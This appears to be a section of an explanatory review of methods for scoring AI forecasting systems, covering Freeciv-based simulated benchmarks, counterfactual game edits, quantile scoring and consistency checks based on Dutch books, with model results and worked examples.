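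## Immediate scoring in simulated worlds and by consistency checks

Two other methods give immediate scores without requiring the tester to hide later news. The tester can ask a system to forecast what will happen in a computer game, or check whether the system's forecasts contradict each other, which can be done before any outcome is known.

### One saved game, hundreds of questions

Lee and colleagues built the benchmark ForecastBench-Sim on the strategy game Freeciv, with the computer playing every civilisation. A program turns the game saved at turn 60 into a report of about 300 lines and six maps. In one game, the Komi have 19 cities and 261 gold and have recently finished the Great Wall. The Uyghurs have just discovered The Republic, which allows a new form of government.

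The forecaster reads the report and answers questions such as whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a matching question about how many cities they will have, the forecaster gives five quantiles. The game then continues, and a program counts the cities.

The program repeats its questions for every 30th turn from 90 to 270, so the tester can choose near or distant deadlines without waiting. Eleven games produced 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 numerical ones. Their answers are far from independent, because if the Komi collapse at turn 100, dozens of them change. But running more games takes only computer time, with no wait like the one for more real elections.

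The nine models in the main comparison had Brier scores between 0.220 (GPT-5.1) and 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Their average worsened from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270, so on the most distant questions they would have done better on average by always answering 50%. Nobody knows yet how well people can do. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 numerical questions, and the average of their forecasts had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have got by spreading the probability evenly over the five answer ranges.

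### Rare events and repeated outcomes

Financial collapses are rare in the real world, but a tester can run hundreds of simulated games and collect as many as she needs. In ForecastBench-Sim, about half of the treasuries at turns 240 and 270 fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts. This serious error may have more to do with the models' knowledge of Freeciv than with their ability to forecast rare events. Treasuries lost over 40% of their peak value in 91% of the games, so a forecaster who knew the game would have expected large losses.

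A tester can also run the same game again from the same saved turn with different random numbers. Let *q* be the probability that an event happens when the game continues, and *f* the forecast. With a single outcome, the expected Brier score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). If the tester runs the game *N* times and compares the forecast with the share of runs in which the event happened, the expected score is

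(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*.

Suppose the true probability *q* is 0.3. When forecasts are scored against one outcome, a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21, and one who says 0.4 has 0.22. When they are scored against the frequency over 100 runs, the expected errors are about 0.002 and 0.012. The gap is the same, but the tester can see that the first forecaster has almost no room to improve. Real events can't be scored this way because they happen only once.

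Reruns reduce the effect of luck only as fast as new independent questions do. Telling these two forecasters apart takes about 340 of either. Reruns are much easier to get, but they test only one forecast.

The best possible score may also be worse than the formula suggests, because the report leaves out some of what is in the saved game. Suppose two games produce identical reports, but in one of them a neighbour is about to attack. If the event being forecast has a 10% chance in one game and a 50% chance in the other, a reader's best forecast is 30%, which is 20 points off in both games.

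Lee and colleagues propose scoring by reruns but have not done it yet. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used reruns to estimate how well any forecaster could do. It is also built on Freeciv but is much larger, with 475 worlds and 18,499 prompts. Li, Yu and colleagues continued the game eight more times from each of 92 saved points and estimated that a forecaster who knew the full state of the game could improve on the base rates by about 0.108 Brier points. The best of the eleven models they tested improved on them by 0.025, even though the yes/no questions stated the base rates.

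### Changing one thing in a copy of the world

Testers can also reload a game to score the conditional forecasts that Alexander wants AI systems to make. Suppose civilisations that become republics usually get richer. Republics may be good for trade, or the leading civilisations may discover The Republic first. The cause is very hard to identify in real countries, because each country has only one history. In Freeciv, the tester can copy the saved game, change one civilisation's government in the copy, and run both versions.

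Lee and colleagues tried this with two changes, a switch to a republic and a gift of 500 gold. Telling the models about the change improved the forecasts of the changed game for all nine, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A control condition tested whether the models were reacting to the change itself or just to a question with "if" in it. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real change of government, its score was 0.360. So the content of the condition mattered, but 0.360 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The model may have adjusted its forecasts in the right direction and still been badly wrong about the changed world.

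CivWorldBench runs four versions of each saved game: one unchanged, one that repeats the unchanged version as a check, one with a real edit, and one with a placebo edit that should hardly matter. For example, the real edit might destroy a civilisation's large cities, while the placebo edit destroys its small ones.

Li and colleagues score a model's predicted effects as 1 minus the total error divided by the total size of the true effects. If an edit makes a civilisation lose four cities, a model that predicts no effect is off by four and scores 0, while one that predicts a loss of ten is off by six and scores −0.5. On the main set of worlds, all eleven models scored below zero, nine of them below −0.3, so they would have scored higher by predicting no effect. Most predicted the direction of the effect correctly more than half the time, but they overestimated its size and changed their forecasts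 about as much for placebos as for real edits.

Two copies of a game can also diverge by chance, because even a trivial edit can change which random numbers the game uses later. In the placebo runs, 44% of the measured quantities differed from those in the unchanged game. This randomness limits how well any model can predict the difference between a single pair of runs, but it can't explain scores below zero, since predicting no effect always scores zero.

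According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. He makes the plausible but untested suggestion that this gap may be similar in Freeciv and the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast.

### When more capable models forecast worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 28 models' numerical forecasts in ForecastBench-Sim with their general capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. At turn 90, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. By turn 270, they forecast worse than less capable models, and the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On the yes/no questions about the same games, more capable models did better (correlation 0.45).

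The two scores disagree because of the upper end of the forecasts. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 new cases a day and is growing quickly. One forecaster puts the 90% quantile for a later date at 5,000 cases and another puts it at 100,000. Then a lockdown works, and there are only 500 new cases on that date. The pinball loss at that quantile is a tenth of the overshoot, with no upper limit, so the first forecaster loses 450 and the second 9,950. But if both also gave a 70% chance of more than 800 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.49, and that score can't exceed 1.

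More capable models recognised growth and extended it further. Their 90% quantiles rose, while their 10% quantiles stayed about as accurate as those of weaker models. To test this explanation, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, and showed the models only the growth. The correlation was −0.62. When the growth was linear and followed by a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, though the paper's appendix describes this control as showing no relationship. Either way, sudden drops alone did not make the more capable models worse.

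Chat training seems to contribute to forecasting errors. At the longest horizon, the smaller Llama 3.1 chat model had at least ten times the error of its untuned version on 41% of simulated epidemics, and the larger chat model did on 63%.

The same reversal appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues chose those episodes because the growth had ended. Their fairest test used 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, without selecting for severity. The correlation fell from 0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. But the models received only unlabelled numbers. Among the 23 models with enough data to compare, adding one sentence that said the numbers described a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Much of the failure on measles therefore came from missing context that a real forecaster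 would have.

Context did not help the models forecast hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise Brazilian prices, but then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. Errors of that size can dominate an average, so a model can rank last because of a few of them. More capable models were better calibrated at the 90% quantile, however. At turn 270, outcomes fell below the models' 90% quantiles only 61% of the time on average, and more capable models came closer to the correct 90%.

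The confidence interval for turn 270 accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of games, of which there were only eleven. Still, the evidence from several kinds of data is enough to show that a benchmark with only yes/no questions can miss very large errors. The quantile questions that ForecastBench plans to add could catch them.

### Does skill at Freeciv carry over?

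Li and colleagues compared their overall score with four real-world leaderboards and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95. Each comparison covered only four to six models, and with four models even a perfect correlation could not be statistically significant on their test. Pooling all the comparisons gave a correlation of 0.73 (p = 0.009).

They conclude that the benchmark measures forecasting ability rather than general capability alone. Their argument is that its correlations with the leaderboards are higher than its correlation of 0.76 with a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. But the more useful comparison is whether the game or the general index better predicts the leaderboards, and an appendix gives those figures for the same models:

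| Real-world leaderboard | Models | Correlation with CivWorldBench | Correlation with general index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

The general index did better on three of the four, and the exception is based on three models. ForecastBench-Sim, tested on a larger sample, has a similar problem. Its yes/no scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions across 30 models, while a general capability index had a correlation of 0.68 with ForecastBench across 23. Someone guessing where a new model will place on ForecastBench could do at least as well by looking up its results on ordinary benchmarks. The games are more useful for providing things the real world doesn't, such as paired histories.

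Developers could also train on the game. The outcomes of new games can't leak, but Freeciv is free to download, so anyone can generate unlimited practice games with answers. For their reference forecaster, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol calculation tools and a manual of Freeciv's rules and of regularities from 447 other worlds. Its overall score rose from 27.7 to 51.2, on a scale where 100 is the estimated ceiling. This gives some idea of how much training on practice games could help.

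Some of that gain came from the tools and the extra work. The manual did not improve Sol's event forecasts, which scored 0.021 above the base rates with it and 0.022 without. The largest gain was in telling real edits from placebos. But a developer could probably raise the total a lot by teaching a model Freeciv, without making it better at forecasting elections. CivWorldBench includes 250 worlds with varied rules, maps and difficulty, which makes this harder, but they all run on the same engine.

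### Forecasts that contradict each other

A consistency check doesn't need a real or simulated outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. If she is willing to buy bets at those prices, a trader can sell her one contract that pays $1 if the event happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. She pays $1.20 for the two and gets back exactly $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

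Her Brier scores on the two questions average 0.26 whatever happens. Answering 50% to both would have given an average of 0.25. The check therefore reveals an error before the event, but fixing the contradiction guarantees an improvement of only 0.01.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure contradictions between forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee from them. The trader can change the forecaster's probabilities in an imagined market. For each question, the market pays her the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability of the actual outcome to the old one. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 both to an event happening and to it not happening, and the trader moves both to 0.5. If the event happens, she loses 0.182 on the first question and gains 0.223 on the second. If it doesn't,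 the gain and loss swap places, so she makes about 0.041 either way.

For a forecast *f* of an event and *g* of its negation, the best guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*f*(1 − *g*)) + √((1 − *f*)*g*)).

The profit is zero when the two forecasts add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about that much. The measure is stricter for forecasts near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.89 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but they give a profit of 0.057.

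A program takes ordinary forecasting questions and generates related ones for ten consistency checks. The forecasting system answers each question separately. In one check, the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A* must equal the chance of both. Contradictions were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a new reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs made from Metaculus and Manifold questions.

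### Do consistent forecasters have better Brier scores?

Paleka and colleagues then compared the contradictions in several 2024 models' forecasts with the models' Brier scores on questions that resolved after their training cutoffs. A positive correlation means models with fewer contradictions forecast better. The last column gives the result, worked out from each check's rules, for a forecaster who always answers 50%.

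| Check | Metaculus and Manifold questions | Questions from news articles | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| The same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| *A* or *B* | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| *A* and *B* | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| *B* given *A* | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| *B* given *A*, then *C* given both | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | passes seven |

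The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, and the combined measure did slightly better. The 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the best result from ten checks on a small group of models. But the checks on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, and a model that always answers 50% fails them.

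Other worthless forecasts pass every consistency check. A forecaster who is certain of one complete account of the future never contradicts herself, however implausible the account. On FutureSearch's questions from late 2025, assigning every event a probability of zero would have earned a Brier score of 0.292, worse than always answering 50%.

Making a system more consistent also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that answers related questions and adjusts its original answer to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on the Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a newer attempt to make related forecasts consistent without reducing their accuracy.

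Training for accuracy doesn't remove every contradiction either. When Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their generated questions, its violations of the "*A* and *B*" check fell by 75%, but its violations of the negation check rose by 46%.

### Newer models and a stricter test

Simple checks may be getting too easy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on the live benchmark Prophet Arena, says most models' handling of mutually exclusive and nested markets is reliable and largely mature. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, still found large differences among 15 more recent models. They asked each model, in separate sessions, about 14 overlapping ranges for a share's next-day return, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar bet across all 14 answers.

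In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two together. The trader can bet a third of a dollar on each of the three and is certain to make 1.1 cents. The trader's average profit ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Differences in profit were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for differences in Brier score. The rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

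Consistency probably works this well as a substitute for waiting for outcomes only on some tasks. The prompt listed the share's last 60 daily returns, and a model that just counted how many fell in each range would be both consistent and fairly accurate. Forecasting an election takes other skills. GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent of the 15 models on the share questions, but in the FutureEval scores that Li and colleagues collected in September, it had −0.26, far below two less consistent models, GPT-5.6 Sol (12.93) and Claude Opus 5 (15.78).

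Consistency also depends on how the tester asks. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less consistent. Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt removed almost all the contradictions, so a system that remembers its earlier answers has an easy way to pass. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty in training. That could make models more useful, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure could learn to score well on it without forecasting better, which would make its consistency score weaker evidence of accuracy.

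Consistency checks are most useful for distant events, where the alternative is to wait years for an answer. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked about daily share returns ten years ahead, which nobody can score until the 2030s. Some of those forecasts already contradict each other, and the average profit was 0.8 cents, about four times as much as for the next day.
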